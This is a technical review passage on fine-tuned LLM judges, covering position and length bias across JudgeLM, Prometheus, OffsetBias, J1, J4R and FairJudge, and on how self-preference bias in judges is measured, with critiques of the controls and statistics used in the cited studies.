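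### Copying GPT-4's verdicts

Early fine-tuned judges were cheaper models trained to imitate a stronger judge. For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected 105,000 instructions with pairs of answers, mostly from 11 open-weight models. GPT-4 scored both answers in each pair and explained the scores. The researchers fine-tuned Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 of these judgments and kept the rest for testing. JudgeLM is a pairwise judge because it sees both answers when it scores them.

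Swapping the order of the answers in training examples, and swapping GPT-4's scores to match, reduced position bias. For a 7B judge trained on 3,500 examples, it raised position consistency from 73.5% to 78.9%. The judge favored whichever answer came first on 15.3% of pairs, down from 19.8%. Training on 10,000 examples without swapping gave 78.3% consistency, so swapping improved consistency about as much as tripling the data did.

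JudgeLM 33B, which learned from GPT-4's verdicts, gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 91.4% of the test pairs, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4. Training on both an example and a copy with the answers swapped keeps the judge from learning any lean GPT-4 has toward one slot, because the original rewards one slot and the copy rewards the other. But if GPT-4 prefers a padded answer, that answer wins in both versions, so the judge can still learn the preference. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure length bias or self-preference.

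The full method also includes training with reference answers. With all 100,000 examples, it raised the 33B judge's consistency from 87.9% to 91.4%, but the 7B judge's only from 82.6% to 83.6%. Agreement with GPT-4 fell by 1.0 points for the 33B judge and 2.6 points for the 7B judge. Some of that loss may be harmless, since a judge that ignores the order of the answers can't match GPT-4 verdicts that depended on it.

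For the reference examples, GPT-4 judged the pairs again with a reference answer in the prompt. The next table shows results for the 7B judge, again trained on 3,500 examples, with references in training, testing or both. For the last two rows, the researchers randomly dropped references from some training examples.

| References in training | References in testing | Agreement with GPT-4 | Position consistency | Followed first / second slot |
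|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% / 6.7% |
| No | Yes | 73.1% | 67.8% | 29.4% / 2.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 80.2% | 81.2% | 11.6% / 7.2% |
| Yes | No | 75.7% | 73.4% | 20.9% / 5.7% |
| Some | No | 76.9% | 77.1% | 17.3% / 5.6% |
| Some | Yes | 80.4% | 81.2% | 11.5% / 7.3% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a judge trained without references does badly when given them, and that a judge trained with references does badly without them. The table clearly supports only the first claim. When given a reference, a judge trained without them became less accurate and much more biased towards the first slot. A judge trained with references but tested without them did almost exactly as well as one that had never had them.

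These results also measure position bias in the same judge with and without a reference, which few studies do. A reference made the judge in the last two rows more consistent, but it lowered consistency from 68.9% to 62.9% for GPT-3.5, which had no such training. A judge may need training with references before they reduce its position bias.

JudgeLM normally gives its scores before its explanation. A version trained to explain first changed its verdict with the order of the answers almost as often, in 25.6% of cases compared with 26.6%. Its changes were less one-sided, though, with 15.1% of verdicts favoring whichever answer came first and 10.6% whichever came second.

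### Why Prometheus's length check was inconclusive

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) tried to keep length bias out of the training data for Prometheus, a pointwise judge. They had GPT-4 write 1,000 scoring rubrics and 20,000 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 then wrote five answers, one for each score from 1 to 5, and feedback explaining each score. They told GPT-4 to use the same number of sentences as the reference answer, so answers averaged around 200 tokens whatever their score. A model can't learn from these examples that longer answers earn higher scores.

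To check the result, Kim and colleagues compared the lengths of test answers that received different scores, and found similar lengths at every score for both Prometheus and GPT-4. But the test sets contained no padded answers meant to mislead a judge. The researchers also built one test set, Feedback Bench, the same way as the training data, with good and bad answers of similar length, so even a judge with a length bias might produce the same pattern there. Kim and colleagues left open whether fine-tuned judges acquire length bias.

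They also considered position bias impossible because Prometheus scores one answer at a time. But its prompt lists the scores in a fixed order, from 1 to 5, and they didn't test whether that order affects its scores. Prometheus did acquire a tendency to be harsh. When human annotators preferred GPT-4's feedback, their main complaint was that Prometheus's was too critical. For preference labels, harshness matters little if it lowers both answers' scores equally.

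### Attractive answers that are wrong

A developer can train the judge on pairs in which the worse answer looks better, instead of making good and bad answers equally long. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built 8,504 such pairs in two ways for *OffsetBias*. For 3,062 of them, GPT-4 changed an instruction into a similar but different one and answered the new version. The researchers paired this polished answer to the wrong question with a plainer answer to the original, from GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset. For the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact or a missing part. The researchers discarded pairs that both GPT-3.5 and an early version of their judge got right.

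They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on 268,000 existing preference examples and another on the same examples plus the new pairs. They tested both on 80 handmade pairs covering six biases, where the worse answer in each pair has a feature that judges tend to favor. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and guessing would score 50%.

| Why the worse answer is tempting | Verdicts | Llama 3 8B | Ordinary data | Ordinary data + OffsetBias |
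|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is much longer | 34 | 23.5% | 76.5% | 85.3% |
| It cites sources, numbers or technical terms | 28 | 53.6% | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| It invents a text that the user forgot to include | 26 | 61.5% | 34.6% | 92.3% |
| It continues the user's text instead of doing the task | 24 | 79.2% | 83.3% | 95.8% |
| It answers a question inside the user's text | 24 | 41.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
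| It gives familiar knowledge instead of what the user asked for | 24 | 58.3% | 75.0% | 83.3% |

Most of the improvement on length came from the ordinary data. The new pairs added only 8.8 points, a difference of three verdicts. But ordinary training had also made the judge worse on invented texts and embedded questions. The new pairs more than reversed both losses, although the judge was still no more accurate than guessing on embedded questions.

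Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces the opposite bias. GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected answers, so the judge could learn to reject GPT-4's style even when the answer is good. That didn't happen on a large scale, since agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 73.7% to 77.9%. But when they used the counterexamples to adjust an existing reward model, its accuracy on the length pairs rose from 41.2% to 82.4%, while its accuracy on the familiar-knowledge pairs fell from 91.7% to 58.3%, a loss of eight correct verdicts out of 24.

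The new pairs also reduced the effect of order, although they target content. Both versions of the judge were trained on swapped copies, yet adding the new pairs raised position consistency on MT-Bench from 78.6% to 88.4%. Leaving out the swapped copies hardly changed that figure (88.3%), while leaving out the pairs with deliberate flaws lowered it to 80.7%. As in the illustrative model, order determines fewer verdicts when a judge gets better at assessing content. Park and colleagues didn't test self-preference.

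### Inherited preferences and poor transfer

A judge can inherit preferences from the model that supplied its training data. Park and colleagues suspect this happened to older fine-tuned judges, because GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers in their training data and tends to write at length. On the length pairs, PandaLM got 0% right, Auto-J 11.8% and the 7B version of Prometheus 2 17.6%.

Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. Llama 2 70B had no special training as a judge and also got 0%, and GPT-3.5 got 20.6%. The older judges may have kept a bias that was common in models of their time. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on labels from different teachers, then check whether each copy favoured its own teacher's answers. Park and colleagues didn't run this test, and the JudgeLM and Prometheus papers don't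 include it either.

The evidence is better that fine-tuned judges do poorly on material unlike their training data. Prometheus 13B's scores correlated at 0.86 with the intended scores on Feedback Bench, even for new rubrics, but at only about 0.47 with GPT-4's scores on three other test sets. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because their training instructions were longer and more detailed than those in the other sets. When they trained a judge on only 12 general rubrics, accuracy on a set of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pairs fell from 73.8% to 67.4%.

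*FairJudge* reports an even larger drop for JudgeLM 7B. The model agreed with the reference labels on 78.0% of its own test set but on only 46.6% of RewardBench, where Qwen3 8B, which wasn't specifically trained as a judge, reached 77.3%. Because JudgeLM can declare ties and RewardBench always has a winner, 46.6% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

A judge can do well on ordinary pairs and still have such weaknesses. In tests by Park and colleagues, PandaLM and Auto-J agreed with people on 70.4% and 73.6% of MT-Bench pairs, close to GPT-3.5's 72.5%. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, they got only 23.4% and 27.4% right. GPT-3.5 also did badly there (31.0%), so fine-tuning may not have caused the weakness, but it didn't remove it. Huang and colleagues (2024), whom Park and colleagues cite, call fine-tuned judges "task-specific classifiers" in their title.

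### Rewards for correct verdicts

Newer methods reward a judge for reaching the right verdict instead of having it copy a teacher's. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge this way on 22,000 synthetic pairs, made so that the better answer was known in advance. For 17,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, a model produced the worse answer by altering the instruction and answering the altered version. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer reached a wrong result.

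The judge is given a pair of responses, writes out its reasoning and picks the better response. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several of these judgments for the same prompt and gives each a reward. It then makes judgments with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. No one has to write example reasoning for the judge to imitate.

Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of every pair in the same training batch. In the basic version, each correct verdict earns a reward of 1. In a stricter version, the judge earns the reward only if its verdicts in both orders are correct, so a judge that always picks the first response earns nothing.

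On JudgeBench, Llama 3.3 70B had a position-consistent accuracy of 48.6%. The version distilled from R1 scored 46.0%, so general reasoning training didn't help Llama on this benchmark, although it did on others. The full R1 model scored 68.9%. J1, a judge also trained from Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60.0%. Much of J1's gain may come from its training pairs, since EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with a different method, scored 56.6%.

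The 70B judge used the basic reward, so its 60.0% doesn't show the effect of the stricter one. Whitehouse and colleagues report results with the stricter reward only for the 8B judge. The table below includes those results and the ones for the pointwise judges. PPE Correctness is a set of answer pairs on questions with known answers. "No clear winner" means a pairwise judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, or a pointwise judge gave both answers the same score.

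| Judge | PPE Correctness, correct / no clear winner | JudgeBench, correct / no clear winner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise | 30.2% / 44.1% | 32.3% / 37.4% |
| J1 8B, pairwise, one order per pair | 38.3% / 36.7% | 36.6% / 32.9% |
| J1 8B, pairwise, both orders | 39.1% / 36.8% | 42.0% / 27.7% |
| J1 8B, pairwise, stricter reward | 43.9% / 28.7% | 45.4% / 26.0% |
| J1 70B, pairwise, both orders | 61.2% / 21.9% | 60.0% / 20.6% |
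| Llama 3.1 8B, pointwise | 42.9% / 25.1% | 46.3% / 26.9% |
| J1 8B, pointwise | 53.8% / 9.4% | 57.7% / 8.0% |
| J1 70B, pointwise | 65.0% / 13.7% | 60.0% / 16.6% |

Showing the 8B judge both orders in training made almost no difference on PPE Correctness. The stricter reward made its verdicts more consistent across orders but not more accurate. Its accuracy, averaged over the two orders, was 58.8% with the basic reward and 58.3% with the stricter one. With the stricter reward, the judge got more pairs right in both orders, but the share it got wrong in both also rose, from about 24% to 27%. A developer who kept only the verdicts that agreed across orders would get more labels with the stricter reward, but about 62% of them would be correct with either reward.

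On JudgeBench, the stricter reward apparently reversed the 8B judge's position bias. The judge was 11.7 points more accurate in the original order than in the swapped order with the basic reward, but 12.3 points less accurate with the stricter one.

Whitehouse and colleagues didn't measure length bias or self-preference separately, but they used RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect small errors despite differences in style. J1 70B scored 82.7%, up from 69.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. The version of Llama distilled from R1 scored 80.8%, so training specifically for judging added little on this benchmark.

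### The same pairs in two formats

J1 also offers an unusually fair comparison of formats, because Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs. This judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 in a separate prompt and is rewarded if the better answer gets the higher score, so the researchers didn't have to decide what score each answer deserved.

They conclude that the pointwise judge does better, and its position-consistent accuracy is higher in three of the four comparisons and equal in the fourth. But this measure is stricter for pairwise judges, because they have to choose correctly in both orders, while a pointwise judge gives each answer one score, which can't depend on the order.

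Suppose instead that a developer wants one label for every pair. The pairwise judge sees the answers in a random order, and a coin toss settles the pointwise judge's ties. Using the stricter reward for the pairwise 8B judge, the expected accuracy is:

| Judge size and test | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, PPE Correctness | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| 8B, JudgeBench | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| 70B, PPE Correctness | 72.6% | 71.9% |
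| 70B, JudgeBench | 70.8% | 68.3% |

Neither format is better overall by this measure. The pointwise advantage on PPE Correctness disappears, and at 70B the pairwise judge is slightly ahead on both tests.

The best format depends on how the developer handles uncertain pairs. On PPE Correctness, the 70B pointwise judge picks a winner for 86% of pairs and is right on 75% of those. The pairwise judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 78% of pairs and is right on 78% of those, but needs two long judgments per pair.

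Training cut the 8B pointwise judge's ties on PPE Correctness from 25.1% to 9.4%. Better judgment probably explains some of the drop, but every training pair had a winner, so a tie could never earn a reward, and the judge may also have learned to separate equally good answers. Coarse scores can hide a preference for style, which fewer ties could expose. Testing the judge on equally correct answers of different lengths would show whether this happened. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pairwise judge that scores each answer. Its score differences were larger than the pointwise judge's, which fits the idea that side-by-side comparison exaggerates differences.

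### Linking the two orders in training

Even when the training data includes both orders of a pair, the training method doesn't automatically treat them as the same problem. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changes GRPO to link the two orders. The modified method samples 16 judgments of the pair in each order. It compares each judgment's reward with the average for its own order and with the average for all 32, then adds the two results.

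Suppose a judge always picks the first answer, so it is right all 16 times when the better answer comes first and wrong all 16 times when it comes second. Ordinary GRPO compares judgments only within each order, where they all earn the same reward, so it provides no training signal. Comparing judgments across both orders puts the wrong ones below average, and training makes them less likely. The comparison within each order is still necessary because without it, a rare correct verdict in the order the judge finds harder earns no more than an easy one in the other order. A judge trained without the within-order comparison barely improved.

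Xu and colleagues started from CompassJudger 7B, an existing fine-tuned judge, and trained it on about 10,000 pairs of answers to maths and reading problems. Its position-consistent accuracy and position consistency appear below. ReasoningJudgeBench is their own set of 1,483 pairs.

| Training | JudgeBench, accuracy / consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench, accuracy / consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond CompassJudger | 49.1% / 68.9% | 37.7% / 68.6% |
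| Imitating Llama 3.1 70B's judgments | 42.9% / 62.9% | 33.0% / 57.1% |
| GRPO, each pair in one order, balanced overall | 52.0% / 73.4% | 41.3% / 75.5% |
| GRPO, each pair in both orders | 51.7% / 77.7% | 42.0% / 78.0% |
| J4R | 56.9% / 81.1% | 45.0% / 80.5% |

Imitating a larger model's judgments made this judge less accurate and more sensitive to order. J4R did better than GRPO with both orders, even when GRPO trained for twice as long.

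As with J1's stricter reward, much of the improvement is in stability. J4R's prompt allows no ties, so the judge's accuracy in a single order can be calculated from the table. It rose only from 64.7% to 66.3% on JudgeBench and from 53.4% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench. Position consistency rose by about 12 points on each test, but more than four of those points came from a larger share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders, and swapping the answers can't reveal those errors.

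Xu and colleagues trained only against position bias and didn't test length bias or self-preference. They chose pairs of answers with similar lengths for ReasoningJudgeBench, so it couldn't show much length bias. Training on reasoning problems also lowered the judge's accuracy on pairs testing helpfulness and safety from 83.3% to 77.8%, although a judge trained the same way from the weaker Qwen2.5 7B improved on these pairs.

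### Training against several biases at once

*FairJudge* has the broadest aims of these methods. Starting from JudgeLM's data, it trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters in three stages. The models first learned to judge by an explicit rubric. They then learned to prefer an unbiased judgment over a biased one when the researchers changed the order, length or formatting of the answers, the style of reasoning, or the model that supplied the judgment. In the last stage, the researchers used GRPO to reward consistency between scores and comparisons.

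The judge earns that reward by agreeing with scores already stored in the data, not by making its own scores and comparisons agree with each other. When it compares two responses, its verdict must match their stored scores, and when it scores one response, its score must be close to the stored one. This pulls both formats towards the same labels, so any bias in those labels can affect both. The second stage has a similar weakness, because the preferred judgment comes from a stronger model, which may also be biased.

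On the developers' own benchmark, the 8B judge's scores and comparisons agreed on 65.5% of pairs, up from 60.6% for the model it started from. The judge's agreement with reference labels also improved, and leaving out the second stage lowered that agreement by 1.1 to 3.4 points on three test sets. But the developers report no flip rates for order, length or formatting, and no test of self-preference. Agreement could have risen because the judge assesses content better, so these figures don't show that any of the biases addressed in the second stage became weaker.

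## Does self-preference depend on format, size or reasoning?

Most developers of the trained judges described above didn't test for self-preference, and swapping the order of the answers can't reveal it. *UDA* (2025) compared judges on the Arena-Hard benchmark and found that some models rated their own answers up to 90% higher than other judges did, while others rated theirs up to 38% lower.

Questions with known answers help researchers measure self-preference because they show when the judge's own answer was wrong. But a judge may accept its own wrong answers only because it can't solve those questions, as in the study by Krumdick and colleagues, so researchers also need to know how it treats other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Studies that omit this comparison can reach different conclusions about how size and reasoning affect self-preference from studies that include it.

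### Preferring a wrong answer to a right one

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). Each judge answered every question, then compared its answers with those of seven other models, from the very small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The prompt didn't name the models that wrote the answers. The judge saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

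Better models preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was usually justified. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer in 55% of all comparisons. When it preferred its own answer and only one of the two was correct, its own was correct 97% of the time.

The researchers then looked at the cases where the judge should have picked the other answer. For a judge J and an opponent G, let n(J, G) be the number of questions that G got right and J got wrong. Let c(J, G) be the number of those on which J still preferred its own answer. The harmful self-preference rate is the average over the seven opponents:

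H(J) = (1/7) × Σ c(J, G) / n(J, G)

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

The rate generally rises with model size on all three benchmarks, but not with every increase. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models give fewer wrong answers but are more likely to prefer their own answer when it is wrong.

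The 86.2% is less reliable than it looks because it averages seven percentages equally, regardless of how many questions each one covers. Five are 100%, and the other two are 53% for GPT-4o and 50% for Mistral Small. The 100% rates probably come from very few problems, since a 72B model seldom fails a maths problem that a weak opponent solves.

Two of the paper's tables also contradict each other. One gives Qwen2.5 72B a harmful rate of 100% on MATH500 against the small model Phi-3.5, but the other implies that it never chose its own wrong answer over a right one from Phi-3.5. The most likely explanation is that the researchers allowed ties in one calculation and forced a choice in the other. If the harmful rates come from forced choices, a judge that guesses will have a rate of 50%, and the smallest Qwen judges are close to that.

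Reasoning lowered the rate of harmful self-preference. Five of the judges gave verdicts directly and then with chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers also tested five reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, matched to those judges in size and family. The table shows the average of the five models in each condition.

| Benchmark | Verdict only | Chain-of-thought | Distilled reasoning model |
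|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
| MMLU | 65.9% | 54.1% | 48.8% |
| MBPP+ | 52.2% | 32.0% | 11.1% |

The order was the same for every model on every benchmark. On MATH500, the chains of thought averaged about 100 to 240 tokens, and the distilled models' traces averaged about 800 to 1,500. But the distilled models judged their own answers, so they faced different mistakes on different questions. Ties may also explain part of the drop. A judge that writes out its verdict can declare a tie. The formula doesn't count ties as harmful, even though the judge failed to pick the right answer.

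### Other models' wrong answers as a control

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues added the missing comparison. They start with a question that the judge got wrong and an opponent got right, and record the probability that the judge gives to its own answer. They then replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer, leave the opponent's right answer in place, and ask again. The pair is about as hard to judge as before, but neither answer is now the judge's own. Subtracting gives the excess:

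excess = average of [P(judge prefers its own wrong answer) − P(judge prefers the third model's wrong answer)]

If several other models got the question wrong, the researchers average over them. They also average over both orders.

On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% against the right ones, and gave other models' wrong answers 42.7%. The excess is 19.3 points, so more than two thirds of the 62.0% would have appeared whoever wrote the wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5% and other models' 35.2%, an excess indistinguishable from zero at 0.3 points. The raw rate alone would suggest that it wrongly preferred its own answers about a third of the time.

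Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The judges were about as uncertain when a pair contained another model's wrong answer as when it contained their own wrong answer. This fits the idea that difficult questions cause much of the apparent bias.

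The 10.4% is an average over very different judges, some of which had a negative excess. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for instance, preferred other models' inferior news summaries to their own inferior ones by 18 to 23 points. GPT-4's result may reflect the quality of the summaries rather than a bias against its own writing, because the substitutes for its summaries came from newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better even when they lost.

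The control matches answers by outcome, requiring both to be wrong or both to be worse than the opponent's. The matched answers can still differ in quality, since one wrong answer can be much more convincing than another.

### Size, with and without the control

The next table shows the raw rate and the excess for the Qwen2.5 judges. AlpacaEval's requests are open-ended, so a panel of three other models decides which answer to each is better.

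| Judge | MATH500, raw / excess | MMLU, raw / excess | MBPP+, raw / excess | AlpacaEval, raw / excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | – | – | – | 49.8 / −0.2 |
| 1.5B | – | – | – | 48.7 / −0.4 |
| 3B | 48.1 / −1.5 | 53.9 / 2.8 | 50.1 / −0.4 | 41.4 / −2.3 |
| 7B | 49.7 / 9.4 | 52.8 / 10.3 | 45.0 / 6.6 | 37.6 / 4.9 |
| 14B | 35.7 / −2.8 | 60.0 / 12.9 | 25.8 / 6.9 | 24.9 / 9.2 |
| 32B | 49.1 / 12.4 | 67.6 / 17.1 | 15.3 / 0.5 | 22.3 / 11.9 |
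| 72B | 54.1 / 20.0 | 62.0 / 19.3 | 25.8 / 10.3 | – |

Larger Qwen judges still tend to show more self-preference when the control is applied. On AlpacaEval, the raw rate at which judges choose their own inferior answers falls with size, but the excess over the control rises, so a larger share of those choices is specific to the judges' own answers.

This helps to explain why Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, reached the opposite conclusion about size. Their measure is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a panel of other models gives the same answers. Against Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5 14B scored 2.1, so the researchers recommend larger judges.

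A judge with no self-preference can score 42 points on this measure. If it picks at random, its own answers win 50% of the time, and if the panel gives them a win rate of 8%, the difference is 42 points. Roytburg and colleagues used the same released answers and found that the 0.5B judge behaved almost exactly like this. It gave a probability of 49.8% to its own inferior answers and 50.0% to those of other models. For a small judge, the *Beyond the Surface* score therefore mostly measures poor judgment.

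The excess may also rise with size for a reason other than self-preference. A 72B model's wrong answers are probably more polished and closer to correct than the smaller models' wrong answers that replace them. A judge could prefer them for that reason alone, and the gap would grow with the judge's ability. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by restricting the substitutes, once to answers that reached the same wrong result and once to answers from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives the excess in percentage points, averaged over the three benchmarks with known answers, with its standard error.

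| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong result | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 2.3 | 2.1 ± 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.6 ± 1.7 | 11.8 ± 2.4 | 3.9 ± 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 ± 1.7 | 7.9 ± 2.5 | 7.9 ± 3.8 |

These three judges kept a positive excess under every rule, but when the substitutes came from similarly able models, only Qwen2.5 72B's excess was more than two standard errors from zero. For four of the other eight judges, the excess was small and changed sign under at least one of the stricter rules. The paper lists only 20 wrong answers for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH500 and 50 on MMLU, so this judge's results on those benchmarks are imprecise. Excluding substitutes from the judge's own model family made little difference.

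### Equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided wrong answers and looked for pairs of equal quality. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 open-ended prompts and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each one out of 10. A pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. They subtracted a baseline from this, which was how often the model chose the answer they had designated as the target when it compared two other models' answers.

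Eight models clearly favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a large open-weight model, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, which gives a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, which gives a bias of −0.229.

In this test, the larger models in each family were less biased towards their own writing. The bias was −0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B, −0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.151 for Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.181 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.152 for Gemma 3 27B. Roytburg and colleagues found an excess of 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, so one judge can favour its own wrong answers to exam questions and still undervalue its own open-ended writing.

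The baseline corrects for guessing, as the control with other models' wrong answers does, because a judge that guesses treats its own answers like any other model's. It can't remove general preferences, such as one for length, although Yang and colleagues say that it does. They count each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target, and the judge can choose only one of the two consistently. The baseline is therefore half of the judge's position consistency, whatever kind of answer the judge favors. If a judge favors long answers and writes them, its own answers will win more often because of their length, and the measure will count this as self-preference. Similarly, Claude's negative figure could come from a bias against some feature that its answers happen to have.

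The matching is also rough. GPT-5 and Gemini disagreed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap the researchers allow within a pair. The scores may slightly underrate answers from generally stronger models.

### Reasoning, with and without the control

Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether chain-of-thought prompting reduces the excess. The table gives the excess in percentage points, first without and then with a chain of thought.

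| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 / −7.3 | 0.3 / −12.2 | 1.0 / 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 / 4.4 | 23.3 / 9.7 | 9.0 / 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 / 18.9 | 10.3 / −4.8 | 6.6 / 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 / 18.4 | 12.9 / 10.3 | 6.9 / 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 / 8.3 | 17.1 / 10.3 | 0.5 / 2.3 |

The researchers call the effect inconsistent and report that self-preference increased on MMLU. The raw rates there did rise for four of the five judges, but the excess fell for all five. Across the whole table, the excess fell in 11 of 15 cases and rose sharply for two Qwen judges on MATH500. Sample sizes also differ greatly with and without a chain of thought. On MMLU, the paper lists 66 wrong answers for Qwen2.5 32B without one and 765 with one, so some of the differences may come from the questions. Chain-of-thought prompting may reduce self-preference on exam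 questions and code, but these results are weaker evidence for that than the steady decline that Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found in the raw rates.

None of the judges in this rerun was a reasoning model, but *Beyond the Surface* tested two, both built on Qwen2.5 32B, by comparing their answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B. The panel's win rate is again the measure of quality.

| Judge | Win rate from the panel | Win rate from the judge itself | Difference |
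|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 60.2% | 62.8% | 2.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 49.0% | 53.8% | 4.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 92.4% | 93.0% | 0.6 |

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models aren't necessarily less biased. But the differences are small: with 500 prompts, the gap between 2.6 and 4.8 points is 11 verdicts. QwQ also had little room to overrate itself, since the panel already gave it 92.4%. The measure doesn't control for how these judges treat other models' inferior answers, so even the 4.8 points could come from ordinary judging errors.

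Yang and colleagues offer a closer comparison, between two versions of Qwen3 235B. The bias was 0.124 for the version that reasons and 0.090 for the one that doesn't. They put the typical standard error of a single figure at about 0.022, so the difference of 0.034 could easily be chance. Both versions favoured their own answers, so reasoning didn't remove the bias.

Two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, had figures of about −0.10. In pairs where one answer was much better, they picked it only 55% and 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. Both models are capable, so the prompt, which asked for a single letter, may not have worked properly with them. Their negative figures are therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

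Asking the judge for an explanation first didn't reliably reduce self-preference in this study either, and sometimes raised it slightly. Yang and colleagues had more success when they made the judge choose between the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased judges.

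### Familiar text as a cause

A judge could favour its own answers because it recognises them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more. A judge could also favour any text that resembles what it would have written, whoever the author is.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of T tokens, it is

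perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token | everything before it))

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model because it tends to generate tokens to which it assigns high probability.

The researchers used answer pairs from Chatbot Arena that people had already compared. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and checked how often each judge chose the answer with lower perplexity, which is the one more familiar to it. Four of the six open-weight judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the effect was about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which hadn't written any of the answers, also responded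 to perplexity more than people did.

If familiarity is the cause, the authorship term s·ΔS in the illustrative model from the first section should be replaced by f·ΔF, where ΔF is how much more familiar answer A is to the judge than answer B. A judge's own answers would get the largest bonus, but answers from related models, or from models trained on similar data, would get a smaller one. Excluding the judge's own answers would then not remove all of the bias. The control with other models' wrong answers would also understate the bias, because some of those answers may be familiar to the judge too.

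Results from *Beyond the Surface* fit this account. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same attractive style, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the 70B version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored 2.1 and 1.1 after fine-tuning on the same conversations, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the standard chat versions. Both experiments made the answers more alike, which should reduce any difference in familiarity. Rewriting may also have narrowed the difference in quality, so it isn't a pure test of familiarity.

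The evidence from perplexity is a correlation observed in old, mostly weak judges. Fluent, conventional answers tend to have low perplexity and may be better in ways the human labels only partly capture. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference in their study, so they didn't test their explanation on it.

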